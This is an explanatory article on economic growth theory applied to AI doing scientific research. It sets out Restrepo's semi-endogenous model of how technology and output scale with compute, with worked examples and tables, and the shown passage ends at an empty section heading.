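# Economic growth when AI systems do scientific research: how technology and output scale with compute

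## What limits growth when people do the research

Economic growth is the rise in the value of the goods and services an economy produces. In the United States, output per person has risen by about 2 percent a year for a century and a half. More machines and more schooling account for part of that, but growth theory traces lasting growth to technology, meaning everything people know about turning work and raw materials into things of value. New technology comes from research, which has always needed human researchers. If computers could do all of that work, the pace of discovery would depend less on how many people there are and more on how much computing the economy has. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out what this would mean for growth by replacing the human researchers in an existing theory with computers. This section explains the original theory.

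### Why ideas differ from machines

The theory starts from the distinction between rival and nonrival goods, which Romer (1990) placed at the centre of growth economics in *Endogenous Technological Change*. A good is rival if one person's use of it keeps others from using it. Machines are rival. Skills are too, because a person who can add cannot do sums in two places at once, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. A design is nonrival. Once an engineer has drawn it up, any number of factories can use it at the same time, and copying it costs very little compared with creating it. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, prefers the phrase "infinitely usable" and gives the example of office software. A million workers need a million computers, but somebody has to write the spreadsheet program only once.

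Romer illustrates what this means for scale with a maker of disk drives. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive. With a $10 million factory and 100 workers, it then makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage (the article prints 2 trillion, evidently counting bytes). A second factory with another 100 workers doubles output to 4 million megabytes with no further design work. If the firm had also doubled its engineering time to 20,000 hours, and this had produced a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories could make, output would have been 6 million megabytes. Doubling all the inputs would then have tripled the original output.

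The same argument applies in general. Let F(Z, X) be the output an economy gets from technology Z and X, a complete list of its rival inputs. Doubling X means building a copy of everything, so output doubles: F(Z, 2X) = 2F(Z, X). If better technology raises output, then doubling Z as well makes output more than double, so F(2Z, 2X) is greater than 2F(Z, X). Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

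Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas rather than ideas per head. A country that doubles its population needs twice as many machines to keep everyone as well equipped, but everyone can use the existing ideas, and twice as many people could find new ones.

### The equation for technology

Let Z stand for the level of technology, g_Z for its growth rate, and R for research input, which for the moment means the number of researchers. Leaving out a constant that depends only on the choice of units, the equation is

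g_Z = Z^(−β) × R

Technology grows faster when more people do research, but a given number of researchers achieves a smaller percentage improvement as technology advances. The difficulty parameter β sets the strength of this effect. With β = 3, an economy that has doubled its technology needs 2³ = 8 times as many researchers to keep technology growing at the same rate. With β = 0, a fixed number of researchers can sustain the same percentage growth for ever.

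The long-run growth rate comes out in a few steps. Suppose that g_Z has settled at some constant value. The right-hand side of the equation must then be constant too, which requires R to grow exactly as fast as Z^β. Since Z^β grows at β times the growth rate of Z, research input must be growing at β × g_Z. Turned round, this gives

g_Z = (growth rate of research input) / β

The economy moves towards this rate from either side. When technology grows faster than this, the drag increases faster than the supply of researchers, so growth slows. When technology grows more slowly, the supply of researchers increases faster than the drag, so growth picks up.

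If a constant fraction of the population works in research, the number of researchers grows at the rate of population growth, n, so g_Z = n/β. With n = 1 percent a year and β = 3, roughly the value Jones uses for the US economy as a whole, technology grows by 0.33 percent a year and doubles in about two centuries. In the simplest version of the model, output is technology multiplied by the number of workers in production, so total output grows by 1.33 percent a year. Because the population grows by 1 percent a year, income per person grows by 0.33 percent.

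This is called semi-endogenous growth because growth comes from research, which is part of the model, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. A country that moves more of its people into research grows faster for a while and ends up with a permanently higher level of technology, but its long-run growth rate stays the same. If β = 3, for example, doubling the number of researchers eventually leaves Z about 26 percent higher than it would otherwise have been (the cube root of 2 is 1.26). The faster growth can last a long time. Jones calculates that in an economy growing at 2 percent, with a long-run rate of 1 percent, growth takes 14 years to fall halfway to the long-run rate if β is 3 and 41 years if β is 1.

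### The puzzle that the theory answered

Romer's model and others from around 1990 in effect set β = 0, which makes the growth rate proportional to the number of researchers. In these models, a larger research workforce permanently raises the growth rate, and if the workforce keeps growing, the growth rate keeps rising.

US growth stayed roughly constant as the number of researchers rose. Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, fitted a straight trend to the logarithm of US output per person between 1880 and 1929 and extended it to 1987. The forecast was only about 5 percent too high. Growth averaged 1.81 percent a year up to 1929 and 1.75 percent afterwards, while the number of scientists and engineers in research and development grew exponentially. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, found that US research employment rose sixfold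 over four decades while productivity growth and patenting stayed roughly constant. Growth rates vary so much from year to year that Jones's comparison cannot rule out an increase of nearly two percentage points between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987. But the early models implied that a sixfold rise in researchers would raise the growth rate roughly sixfold, and a miss that large is hard to attribute to noise.

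In a companion article, *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Jones altered Romer's model so that long-run growth depended on population growth rather than the size of the research workforce. Kortum reached a similar conclusion by modeling research as a search in which researchers draw new techniques at random from a range of possibilities. The better the techniques already in use, the fewer draws beat them. In *Endogenous Growth without Scale Effects* (1998), Segerstrom built another model to explain the same pattern, in which research effort rose steadily but growth showed no upward trend.

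Some economists instead explain the evidence with models in which improving any one product does not require ever more researchers. A larger population develops more kinds of product, and researchers spread out over them, so the number working on each stays the same. Growth can then continue even if the population does not grow. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, pointed out that this result requires the number of products to rise exactly in proportion to population. If it rises more slowly, the models return to the old prediction of accelerating growth, and if it rises faster, long-run growth again depends on population growth. Trammell, in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, found another problem: in almost all of these models, an economy could produce infinite output almost immediately by rapidly cutting its range of products and concentrating its research on the remainder.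 Trammell nonetheless considers the dispute open, and guesses that rising difficulty explains most, but not all, of the long decline in progress per unit of research. Restrepo's model is semi-endogenous, so its results depend on the semi-endogenous view being broadly right.

### Where past growth came from

Even if population growth sets the long-run rate, it does not account for most of the growth that has already happened. In the 2021 survey, Jones divides the 2 percent annual growth of US output per person since 1950 roughly as follows:

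| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| A larger share of the workforce in research | 0.7 |
| More schooling | 0.5 |
| Better allocation of people and capital | 0.3 |
| Population growth, through more researchers | 0.3 |
| A larger share of the population in work | 0.2 |

Jones attributes around 20 percent of growth to population growth and more than 80 percent to schooling, allocation and research intensity, though the rounded figures give that second total only if the rise in employment is included. Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope exercise, and parts of it are uncertain. The split between population and research intensity rests on assumption more than measurement. Jones assumes that each 1 percent of additional research input eventually raises technology by a third of a percent, which corresponds to β = 3, and that the workforce grows by 1 percent a year. This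 gives the 0.3 points for population, and Jones attributes the remaining growth in ideas to research intensity. The figure for allocation relies on an estimate of what the US economy gained between 1960 and 2010 as discrimination against women and Black Americans declined. Other work found that allocation within manufacturing had worsened, though much of that may be measurement error.

Every source of growth in the table except population growth has a ceiling, so the broad conclusion does not depend on precise figures. Americans born in the 1880s had about 7 years of schooling and those born in the 1970s almost 14, but later cohorts have had no more, and years of schooling are ultimately limited by the length of a life. The employed share of the population rose from about 55 to 62 percent and cannot pass 100, and the same ceiling applies to the share of workers in research. Allocation can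 improve only until every worker and machine is in its best use. Each of these changes raises the level of income and adds to growth while it is under way, sometimes for decades. Once they have all ended, the growth rate is n/β, which on Jones's figures is about 0.3 percent a year instead of 2.

The number of researchers may still have a lot of room to grow, though not without limit. Jones estimates that the world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers among more than 7 billion people, and women made up less than 12 percent of US inventors as late as 2016. As China, India and other countries grow richer, the number of researchers might increase threefold or sevenfold. With β = 3, that would raise technology by 44 or 91 percent in the long run. If half of the gain arrived within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth over that period. But growth in US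 research employment has slowed, from 3.4 percent a year in 1981–2003 to 2.1 percent in 2003–2018.

Better researchers cannot easily substitute for more researchers either. If each year of education makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, 20 years of education give every generation of researchers the same fixed advantage over unschooled workers. For quality to drive permanent growth, people whose parents were twice as skilled would have to learn twice as much from each hour of study, and Jones finds essentially no evidence that they do.

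### When the population shrinks

Population growth may not last. In 2015–2020, women in high-income countries had 1.7 children on average, fewer than the two or slightly more needed to keep a population stable without immigration. The world average was still 2.5, but it had been falling for decades.

With a constant population, the equation still lets technology advance without limit, at a rate that dwindles towards zero. With a shrinking one, technology stops at a ceiling. If the number of researchers falls at a steady rate η, and technology is now growing at rate g₀, its final level is

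Z_final = Z_today × (1 + β × g₀/η)^(1/β)

Suppose that β = 3, that technology grows by 1 percent a year today, and that the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year. The bracket equals 4, and its cube root is about 1.59, so technology would level off 59 percent above its present level. Living standards would stagnate while the population dwindles away, an outcome Jones calls the "Empty Planet" after a book on population decline by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson. If β is zero, the ceiling is higher but still finite, because a vanishing population can only ever do a finite amount of research.

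### Compute, an input that people can build

Restrepo defines compute, written Q, as the number of computations that the economy can perform per unit of time with its chips and data centres. The usual unit is the flop, one arithmetic operation per second on numbers with a decimal point. For physical work, Restrepo uses Q to mean computation combined with the energy that machines need to do the work.

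Compute is rival, like labour. A chip that is busy with one calculation is not available for another, so an economy has to choose what to use its compute for. But the supply of compute grows differently from the supply of researchers. Firms buy chips and electricity and build data centres when they expect them to be profitable, whereas families do not base the number of children they have on the demand for scientists, and a new researcher takes more than two decades to raise and educate. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's compute rose from 10^15 flops in 1980 to 10^18 in 2007, an average of about 29 percent a year, and that peak capacity is now about 10^21. The same chapter cites estimates that a single human brain performs the equivalent of 10^16 to 10^18 flops. In the theory, R does not have to consist of people, so if computers can do research, R can keep growing while the population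 shrinks.

Economists use the same letters for different things. In Jones's 2021 survey, A is technology and λ measures how much researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. In the 1998 paper, β relates to the number of products, and 1 − φ represents the difficulty of finding ideas. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) uses A and B for technology and α as an exponent on capital. The notation here follows Restrepo's, with R and p added.

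| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z | technology, the stock of productive knowledge that multiplies the output of all production work |
| Y | output, the total value of goods and services produced |
| Q | compute |
| R | research input, from people or computers |
| n | growth rate of the population |
| g_Z, g_Y, g_Q | growth rates of technology, output and compute |
| β | difficulty parameter: how strongly each advance in technology slows the next |
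| λ | science share: the fraction of compute that goes to research, with the rest going to production |
| α | compute requirement: the compute needed to replace one unit of human work on a given task, infinite if no computer can do it |
| p | parallel-research exponent: the percentage rise in the pace of discovery when simultaneous research input rises by 1 percent (equal to 1 in the equation for technology above) |

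## How scientific work passes from people to computers

In the equation for technology, research input R has so far been the number of researchers. Restrepo replaces that number with a list of research tasks, such as designing an experiment, running it and analysing the data. Either people or computers can do each task, and computers take on more of them as compute grows. Extra compute has diminishing returns as long as only people do some of the necessary tasks, but once computers work on all of them, research grows at nearly the same rate as compute.

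### Research as a list of tasks

The amount of work done on task i is

X_i = L_i + Q_i / α_i

where L_i is the number of scientists working on the task, Q_i is the compute used for it and α_i is its compute requirement. One scientist does one unit of work, so if α_i = 4, then 10 scientists and 20 units of compute together do 15 units. Better algorithms lower α, while more chips and data centres raise Q.

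Scientists can do only the tasks that match their skills, and Restrepo holds their number fixed. Compute can go to any task, in research or in production, subject to one limit on the total:

compute used for research + compute used for production ≤ Q

A function G combines the work done on each task into research input, R = G(X_1, X_2, …). Restrepo assumes that more work on any task raises R, that each extra unit of work on a single task adds no more to R than the one before, and that doubling the work on every task doubles R.

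### The two premises

Restrepo's first premise is that every α eventually settles at a finite value, so that enough compute could do any task people now do. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) in this way, as the know-how for turning compute into every kind of useful work. This includes physical work, such as handling samples in a laboratory, because computers can control machines. The definition concerns only what is feasible. It may still make sense to leave tasks with a very high α to people and use the compute elsewhere.

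The second premise is that compute grows without limit. For science, Restrepo makes the stronger assumption that compute grows exponentially at a constant rate g_Q. The proof that computers take on every bottleneck task requires only unlimited growth. Restrepo uses the exponential path later to calculate growth rates.

Both premises are assumptions rather than forecasts. Restrepo wrote the chapter for a conference that the National Bureau of Economic Research held at Stanford in September 2025. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek asked the participants to assume that highly capable AI exists and to work out what would follow, as they explain in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*.

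On the first page, Restrepo discloses membership of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 9, 2025. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, describes the council as a group of economists who advise it on AI's effects on labor markets, growth and society (Anthropic, 2025). Korinek, one of the conference's three organisers, is also a member. Readers can check the mathematics, so any influence from the connection would more likely show in the choice of premises than in the derivation.

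### Bottleneck and supplementary tasks

Whether people can remain the only ones doing a research task depends on how the task's value changes as everything else expands. Restrepo defines this value as the additional research that one more unit of the task would produce.

A task is a **bottleneck** if research can grow without limit only when the amount of the task or its value does too. A task is **supplementary** if research can grow without limit while both its amount and its value stay bounded. Restrepo's first draft of *We Won't be Missed* (July 2025) called supplementary tasks "accessory".

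Restrepo's examples come from the whole economy. Producing energy, growing food, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science are probably bottlenecks. Arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics may be supplementary, because people could value them without regarding a limited supply as a crisis. Restrepo simplifies the analysis of science by treating all research tasks as bottlenecks.

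The term "bottleneck" has caused some confusion. Benzell and Fradkin discuss the chapter in a podcast episode, *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* Fradkin, who attended the conference, reports that participants wanted Restrepo to choose another word. They were using "bottleneck" for a small step that AI cannot yet complete in a present-day process. Restrepo means work that an economy will always want more of, whoever does it.

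A bottleneck in Restrepo's sense need not stop growth either. Suppose research combines two tasks according to R = (√X1 + √X2)². If X2 stays fixed while X1 grows, research eventually grows almost in proportion to X1. But one more unit of task 2 adds 1 + √(X1/X2) units of research, which rises without limit as X1 grows, so task 2 is a bottleneck. If instead R = X1 + X2, one more unit of task 2 always adds one unit of research, so task 2 is supplementary.

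Economists describe such differences with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Benzell suggests on the podcast that bottlenecks are tasks with an elasticity of one or less. Restrepo's definition is broader, since it also includes tasks combined as (√X1 + √X2)², which have an elasticity of two.

### Why computers end up doing every bottleneck task

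Suppose that scientists alone went on doing some bottleneck task for ever. Restrepo's proof shows that this would waste compute.

1. Research can grow without limit. If the economy divided its research compute equally among the tasks, the work done by computers on each task would grow in proportion to compute. Since doubling every task doubles research, research would grow at least that fast too. The best division of compute must do at least as well.
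2. A fixed number of scientists can do only a limited amount of the task. Because it is a bottleneck, its value must therefore rise without limit.
3. Computers could do one more unit of the task with α units of compute. The cost is the research that this compute would otherwise have produced elsewhere. Once the compute requirements have settled, that cost cannot keep rising, because adding compute to the same number of scientists never makes an extra unit of compute more productive.
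4. The value of the task therefore overtakes the cost of doing it with compute. From then on, moving some compute into the task raises total research, and an economy that uses its compute efficiently will do so.

Step 2 of the argument fails for a supplementary task, because the task's value may never reach the cost of the compute. If it doesn't, people keep doing the task, and the limited amount they can do does not stop research from growing.

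Restrepo calls a task automated once computers do some of it, even if scientists still work on it too. The proof also assumes that doubling the work on every task doubles research output. In *Discussion*, their commentary on the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth even if computers did all the work. Doubling the work would then not double research output unless AI could also replace those materials.

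The proof also doesn't give a date. A high α delays automation, possibly for a very long time. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, illustrates this with an economy that has one cognitive task and one physical task. Compute grows by about 22 percent a year, and replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as replacing an hour of cognitive work. Computers begin to take over the cognitive task after about 11.5 years and the physical task after about 92. Bara's inputs are rough, but they show that "eventually" could mean a decade or most of a century. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of computer vision, which estimated that people would remain cheaper for decades at work computers could already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

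If α is infinite, step 3 fails, because no amount of compute can do the task. Economists disagree about how much such tasks would slow research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several models in which research steps that are hard to improve limit what AI can add.

### Why comparative advantage does not protect a task

The result seems to conflict with the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* explains the principle with a master weaver who is better than the apprentice at every part of the job. The apprentice still winds all the bobbins, because winding them would take the master away from the loom. By analogy, one might expect scientists always to keep some tasks, even if computers were better at all of them.

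Comparative advantage determines which tasks people should do, but others may do them too. If the master's working hours increased a thousandfold and the apprentice's did not, the apprentice could no longer wind enough bobbins to keep the looms running, and the master would have to wind some too.

In slides for the conference, Restrepo illustrates this with bread and wine. If AI systems made only bread and people made only wine, the supply of bread would keep growing while the supply of wine stayed fixed. People who wanted more of both would start using AI to make wine too. This is consistent with Ricardo. When two countries trade and each can make two goods, at least one country specialises, but the other need not. A large enough country, like the computers in Restrepo's economy, makes both goods and sets their relative price, while the small country specialises in one.

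### An example with two tasks

A small example shows what happens to research as compute moves into the last task that people had to themselves. Suppose that research requires two tasks and that

R = √(X1 × X2)

The compute requirement is α1 = 1 for task 1 and α2 = 4 for task 2. For simplicity, all compute goes to research, and there are already at least as many units of compute as scientists. All H scientists then work on task 2, where each saves four units of compute instead of the one they would save on task 1.

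At first, computers do only task 1, so X1 = Q and X2 = H. This gives

R = √(Q × H)

Four times as much compute only doubles research, because compute speeds up the analysis while the number of people designing the experiments stays at H.

Compute should enter task 2 once Q exceeds 4H. Moving one unit of compute from task 1 to task 2 lowers X1 by a fraction 1/Q and raises X2 by a quarter of a unit, which is a fraction 1/(4H) of its level. The two tasks count equally in the formula, so the move raises research if 1/(4H) is greater than 1/Q.

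After that, each scientist is interchangeable with four units of compute, and the economy in effect has Q + 4H units to divide between the tasks. The best division gives half to each. Task 1 gets (Q + 4H)/2 units of work. Task 2 gets the same resources but needs four times as much for each unit of work, so X2 = (Q + 4H)/8. Multiplying the two and taking the square root gives

R = (Q + 4H) / 4

The table applies these formulas to 100 scientists. It also shows the case where no computer can do task 2, so research stays at √(Q × H).

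| Compute | Research if only people can do task 2 | Research added by one more scientist | Research if computers can do both tasks | Research added by one more scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 200 | 1 | 200 | 1 |
| 1,600 | 400 | 2 | 500 | 1 |
| 6,400 | 800 | 4 | 1,700 | 1 |
| 25,600 | 1,600 | 8 | 6,500 | 1 |

If only people can do task 2, research doubles each time compute quadruples. If computers can do both tasks, the last two quadruplings multiply research by 3.4 and then 3.8, and the factor would approach 4 with further quadruplings.

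The formula √(Q × H) multiplies compute by the number of scientists, so there is no research without scientists, and doubling their number raises research by 41 percent however much compute there is. The formula (Q + 4H)/4 adds the contributions of compute and scientists instead. With 6,400 units of compute, 100 scientists contribute 100 of the 1,700 units of research. Doubling their number would raise research by about 6 percent, and if they all left, the computers would still produce 1,600 units.

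Restrepo shows that the same change occurs however many tasks there are and however they combine, as long as they are all bottlenecks and doubling all of them doubles research. Once computers work on every task, one can convert each scientist into an equivalent amount of compute and add up the total. Research is then proportional to that total:

R = B × (λQ + compute equivalent of all scientists)

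Here λQ is the compute devoted to research, and B is the research that one unit of compute produces when it is well divided among the tasks. In the example, λ is 1 and B is one quarter.

### What a scientist's work is then worth

A scientist's compute equivalent is the highest α among the tasks that the scientist can do. In the example, a scientist who can do both tasks is worth four units of compute, because the economy saves that much when the scientist works on task 2. Scientists therefore keep some value even when computers can do every task, because their work saves compute that always has other uses.

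But an extra scientist no longer becomes more valuable as people become scarcer relative to compute. In the table, if only people can do task 2, one more scientist adds 0.5 units of research when there are 100 units of compute and 8 when there are 25,600. If computers can do both tasks, the gain stops rising at 1 unit.

How automation affects scientists depends on what was holding it back. Restrepo distinguishes two cases for workers in general: either compute was too scarce, or nobody had found a method. Suppose a method for doing task 2 with compute has always existed. Computers start doing the task when compute passes 400 units. At that point one more scientist contributes 1 unit of research, and this contribution stays at 1 as compute grows. Now suppose nobody discovers the method until there are 6,400 units of compute. Research then jumps from 800 to 1,700 units, and the contribution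 of one more scientist drops from 4 units to 1. Measured in compute, a scientist's worth falls from 64 units to 4. Scientists lose the most when a breakthrough comes late, because the shortage of people has had longer to drive up the value of their work.

In a competitive market, scientists earn what it would cost to buy enough compute to do their work. In the version of Restrepo's model without research, the price of compute settles at a constant level and wages stop growing. When research keeps improving technology, the same compute produces ever more output, so a wage equal to the price of four units of compute can keep rising. Total output rises even faster because the amount of compute is also growing, so people's share of income shrinks towards zero.

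Restrepo illustrates how small the human contribution could become by comparing billions of human brains, at up to 10^18 flops each, with the 10^54 flops that the economy might have in the very long run. At present, however, the world's roughly 10 million researchers, at 10^16 to 10^18 flops each, would be equivalent to 10^23 to 10^25 flops, which exceeds the current peak computing capacity of about 10^21 flops. Compute would have to grow at least a hundredfold to match the researchers, even if all of it went to research.

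However, the brain's processing power is only a stand-in for α. A computer might need much more than a brain for some research tasks and much less for others. Bara cites estimates that a language model of GPT-4's generation uses 10^11 to 10^13 flops on reasoning tasks, a thousand times less than the lower estimate for the brain. If research tasks needed so little, the existing stock of compute could already do more research than all the scientists, though only on tasks that such a model could do.

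### Does AI have to be able to do everything?

Thompson and colleagues question whether compute can replace people in every task, as Restrepo's definition of AGI requires. People value some work because a person did it. Their example is sport, where spectators care about human struggle and achievement, and it is hard to say how much compute would be equivalent to an athlete.

Restrepo gives a high α to tasks that people prefer humans to do. A patient might want a human therapist, but would perhaps accept an AI system that matched the best therapists, never got tired and was available at any hour. This argument is more convincing for therapy, where the patient wants to get better, than for sport, where the audience wants to watch people. In the slides, Restrepo adds that sport and art compete with AI-generated entertainment and are unlikely to be bottlenecks. The preference for humans matters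 less for research, since a vaccine works equally well whoever designed it.

Thompson and colleagues do not think that their objection does much damage to the theory, because growth may not require computers to do everything. They propose a weaker definition, under which an economy has AGI if there is some set of tasks such that

- computers can do every task in the set with a finite amount of compute, and
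- output can grow without limit if all the tasks in the set do.

In one example, every task is supplementary, so expanding any one task without limit is enough to keep the whole economy growing. Computers could then drive growth by doing just one task while people kept all the others.

Under the weaker definition, growth can continue, but it need not keep pace with compute. In research, the difference depends on how the tasks combine. Suppose computers can do task 1, with α1 = 1, while H scientists do task 2, which computers can't help with.

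| How the tasks combine | Elasticity of substitution | Research as compute grows |
|---|---|---|
| R = (√X1 + √X2)² | 2 | Approaches proportional growth |
| R = √(X1 × X2) | 1 | Grows with the square root of compute |
| R = X1 × X2 / (X1 + X2) | 0.5 | Never exceeds H |

With an elasticity of 0.5, automating task 1 alone does not meet the discussants' condition, because research has a ceiling. With an elasticity of 1 or 2, automating task 1 alone does meet it. When the elasticity is 1, research input grows half as fast as compute, so by the equation for technology, the long-run growth rate of technology is half what it would be if computers could do both tasks. When the elasticity is 2, research grows nearly in proportion to compute, which is close to the fully proportional growth that occurs when computers can do every task.

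## Why output comes to grow faster than compute

Once computers work on every research task, the pace of research depends on how much compute the economy has. Compute then raises output in two ways. Part of it does production work directly. The rest does research, which improves the technology that multiplies all production work. Restrepo shows that growth settles at

g_Z = g_Q / β

g_Y = g_Q × (1 + 1/β)

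If compute grows by 20 percent a year and β = 3, technology grows by 6.7 percent a year and output by 26.7 percent. These rates compound continuously, so compute is 1.22 times as large after a year.

### Research as a running total

Let S be the compute equivalent of all scientists, which stays constant as long as their number does. Research input is R = B × (λQ + S), so the equation for technology becomes

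g_Z = Z^(−β) × B × (λQ + S)

Restrepo keeps the science share λ constant here and treats the best choice of λ as a separate problem.

Z appears on both sides, but the equation becomes simple when written in terms of Z^β. This quantity grows β times as fast as Z, so it increases each year by β × g_Z × Z^β. Since g_Z × Z^β equals R, this means that

yearly increase in Z^β = β × R

A unit of research therefore adds the same amount to Z^β however advanced technology already is, so Z^β is in effect a running total of all the research ever done. Ideas get harder to find because technology grows only as the β-th root of that total. With β = 3, for example, the total has to rise eightfold for technology to double.

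The next step is to add up the research. When compute grows at a constant rate, the research compute that the economy uses between year 0 and year t comes to λ(Q_t − Q_0)/g_Q. Scientists contribute S × t over the same period. The level of technology in year t is therefore given exactly by

Z_t^β = Z_0^β + βB × [λ(Q_t − Q_0)/g_Q + S × t]

The starting level of technology is a constant, and the scientists' contribution grows along a straight line. The computers' contribution grows exponentially, so it eventually dwarfs both. What remains is the approximation in Restrepo's Proposition 9:

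Z^β ≈ (βB/g_Q) × λQ

From then on, Z^β doubles whenever compute doubles, so the two grow at the same rate. Z^β grows at the rate β × g_Z and compute at the rate g_Q, so g_Z = g_Q/β.

The g_Q in the denominator reflects how much research has accumulated. If compute grows 20 percent a year, all the compute ever used equals five years' use at the current level, compared with ten years' use if it grows 10 percent a year. An economy whose compute grows faster therefore has less advanced technology at any given level of compute, although it reaches that level much sooner.

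### From technology to output

When computers work on every production task as well, output is

Y = Z × A × [(1 − λ)Q + compute equivalent of all production workers]

where A is the output that one unit of compute would produce if Z were 1. As compute grows, the workers' part of the bracket becomes negligible, and output becomes proportional to Z × Q. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, so g_Y = g_Z + g_Q, which is the formula in Proposition 10. In the example with 20 percent growth, compute doubles about every 3.5 years, technology every 10.4 years and output every 2.6 years.

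Suppose an economy on this path suddenly doubles its compute, which then keeps growing at 20 percent a year from the higher level. Output doubles at once, because twice as much compute is doing production work. Technology is unchanged at first, because the stock of past research is the same. After five years, technology is 18 percent higher than it would have been without the doubling, and output is 2.35 times as high. In the long run, Z^β is twice as high, so technology is 1.26 times as high (the cube root of 2) and output is 2 × 1.26 = 2.52 times as high.

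This is called increasing returns to compute. Romer's disk-drive maker had to double its engineering time as well as its factories and workers to more than double its output. Compute can do the work of both the factory and the engineers, so doubling compute alone more than doubles output.

When people do the research, the same multiplier, 1 + 1/β, applies to population growth, but much of the growth in output goes to the additional people. Adding compute does not increase the number of people who share the output, so with a constant population, output per person would grow as fast as total output, at 26.7 percent in the example.

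### Three ways to use the same compute

Restrepo compares an economy that uses compute for both purposes with economies that use it for only one. The last column shows how much each economy's output would grow over 30 years if it were already growing at its long-run rate.

| Use of compute | Long-run output growth | With g_Q = 20% and β = 3 | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production only | g_Q | 20% | 403 times as high |
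| Science only | g_Q/β | 6.7% | 7.4 times as high |
| Both | g_Q(1 + 1/β) | 26.7% | 2,981 times as high |

In the production-only economy, a fixed number of scientists may keep improving technology, but their contribution to growth falls towards zero. Output still keeps pace with compute because computers do more and more production work. In the science-only economy, a fixed number of people do all the production work, and output grows only because better technology makes them more productive. When computers do both production and science, the two increases multiply, and output rises by a factor of 403 × 7.4.

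With β = 3, the production-only economy grows three times as fast as the science-only one. If β were below 1, the science-only economy would grow faster. Using compute for both gives the highest growth rate whatever the value of β.

The long-run growth rate is also the same for every constant science share between zero and one. A larger science share raises only the level of technology in the long run, as does a larger share of people working in research.

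### Faster growth without an explosion

Growth does speed up on the way to the long-run rate. Restrepo's appendix contains an equation for this, which in the notation used here becomes

growth rate of g_Z = g_Q − β × g_Z

Suppose technology is growing by 1 percent a year when computers start doing nearly all research. With g_Q = 20 percent and β = 3, its growth rate then rises as follows.

| Years | Growth rate of technology |
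|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 3.8% |
| 20 | 6.0% |
| 30 | 6.6% |

Growth nearly quadruples in the first ten years but levels off at 6.7 percent. Someone with only those ten years of data might well think that an explosion had begun. If technology started out growing faster than 6.7 percent, its growth would slow to that rate.

Growth is explosive only if its rate keeps rising, and Restrepo's model has no mechanism for this. Better technology raises the output of production compute, but it does not increase the amount of compute or make research compute more productive.

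*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for whether progress can accelerate by itself. The test is whether the growth rate is higher when the level of technology is higher, with all outside inputs, including labor and compute, held fixed. The answer depends on an elasticity, the percentage change in the yearly addition to technology when the existing level is 1 percent higher. Growth accelerates if the elasticity is above one, stays steady if it is exactly one, and slows toward zero if it is below one.

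In Restrepo's model, the yearly addition to technology is Z^(1−β) × R, so its elasticity with respect to Z is 1 − β. This is below one for any positive β, and with β = 3 it is −2. Without more compute, growth would slow. The steady exponential growth in Proposition 10 therefore comes from the growth of compute rather than from the effect of existing technology on further progress.

Automating all research therefore does not guarantee an explosion. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would certainly set off an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues reply that this may not happen if ideas become harder to find or some input becomes a bottleneck.

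But in their own models, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find further improvements faster. Restrepo's long-run result lacks this feedback loop because he assumes that the compute requirement α of every task eventually reaches a final value. He also takes the growth of compute as given, whereas a richer economy might build more computers, which would create another feedback loop.

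The absence of an explosion therefore results partly from these assumptions. Restrepo states flatly in the introduction that automating science does not lead to a singularity. The mathematics supports only the more careful wording next to the proposition, that there is "not necessarily" an explosion because one would require an exploding amount of compute.

### If compute stops growing

Suppose that compute stays at a fixed level and a constant share of it continues to do research. Research input is then constant, and the running total Z^β rises by the same amount every year. If technology is growing at the rate g₀ when compute stops growing, its level t years later is

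Z_t = Z_0 × (1 + β × g₀ × t)^(1/β)

and its growth rate is g₀/(1 + β × g₀ × t). After a long time, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and the growth rate is close to 1/(βt), whatever g₀ was. The table shows what would happen if technology had been growing by 6.7 percent a year, with β = 3.

| Years since compute stopped growing | Growth rate of technology | Technology relative to the start |
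|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 3.3% | 1.26 |
| 10 | 2.2% | 1.44 |
| 20 | 1.3% | 1.71 |
| 50 | 0.6% | 2.22 |
| 100 | 0.3% | 2.76 |

Output growth immediately falls from 26.7 to 6.7 percent because production compute has stopped growing, and then declines along with technology growth. Technology takes 35 years to double, then 280 years to double again. It has no upper limit, but each further doubling takes eight times as long as the one before.

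Groth, Koch and Steger (2009), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, derive the same formula and argue that economists have paid too little attention to this kind of growth. They object to the habit of treating all slower-than-exponential growth as stagnation, and cite a 1998 article by Young that describes development in such an economy as grinding to a halt. In their analysis, the constant research input is the labor force rather than compute, but the mathematics is the same.

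They also show that growth of this kind depends on how much people care about the future. If society gives future generations the same weight as the present one, it can be best to continue research forever, and consumption can then grow without limit. If society discounts the future at a constant positive rate, under the best plan everyone eventually moves from research into production and growth stops, because the knowledge gained from another year of research becomes too small to justify the consumption people would give up for it. The table assumes that research continues regardless.

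### If the population shrinks

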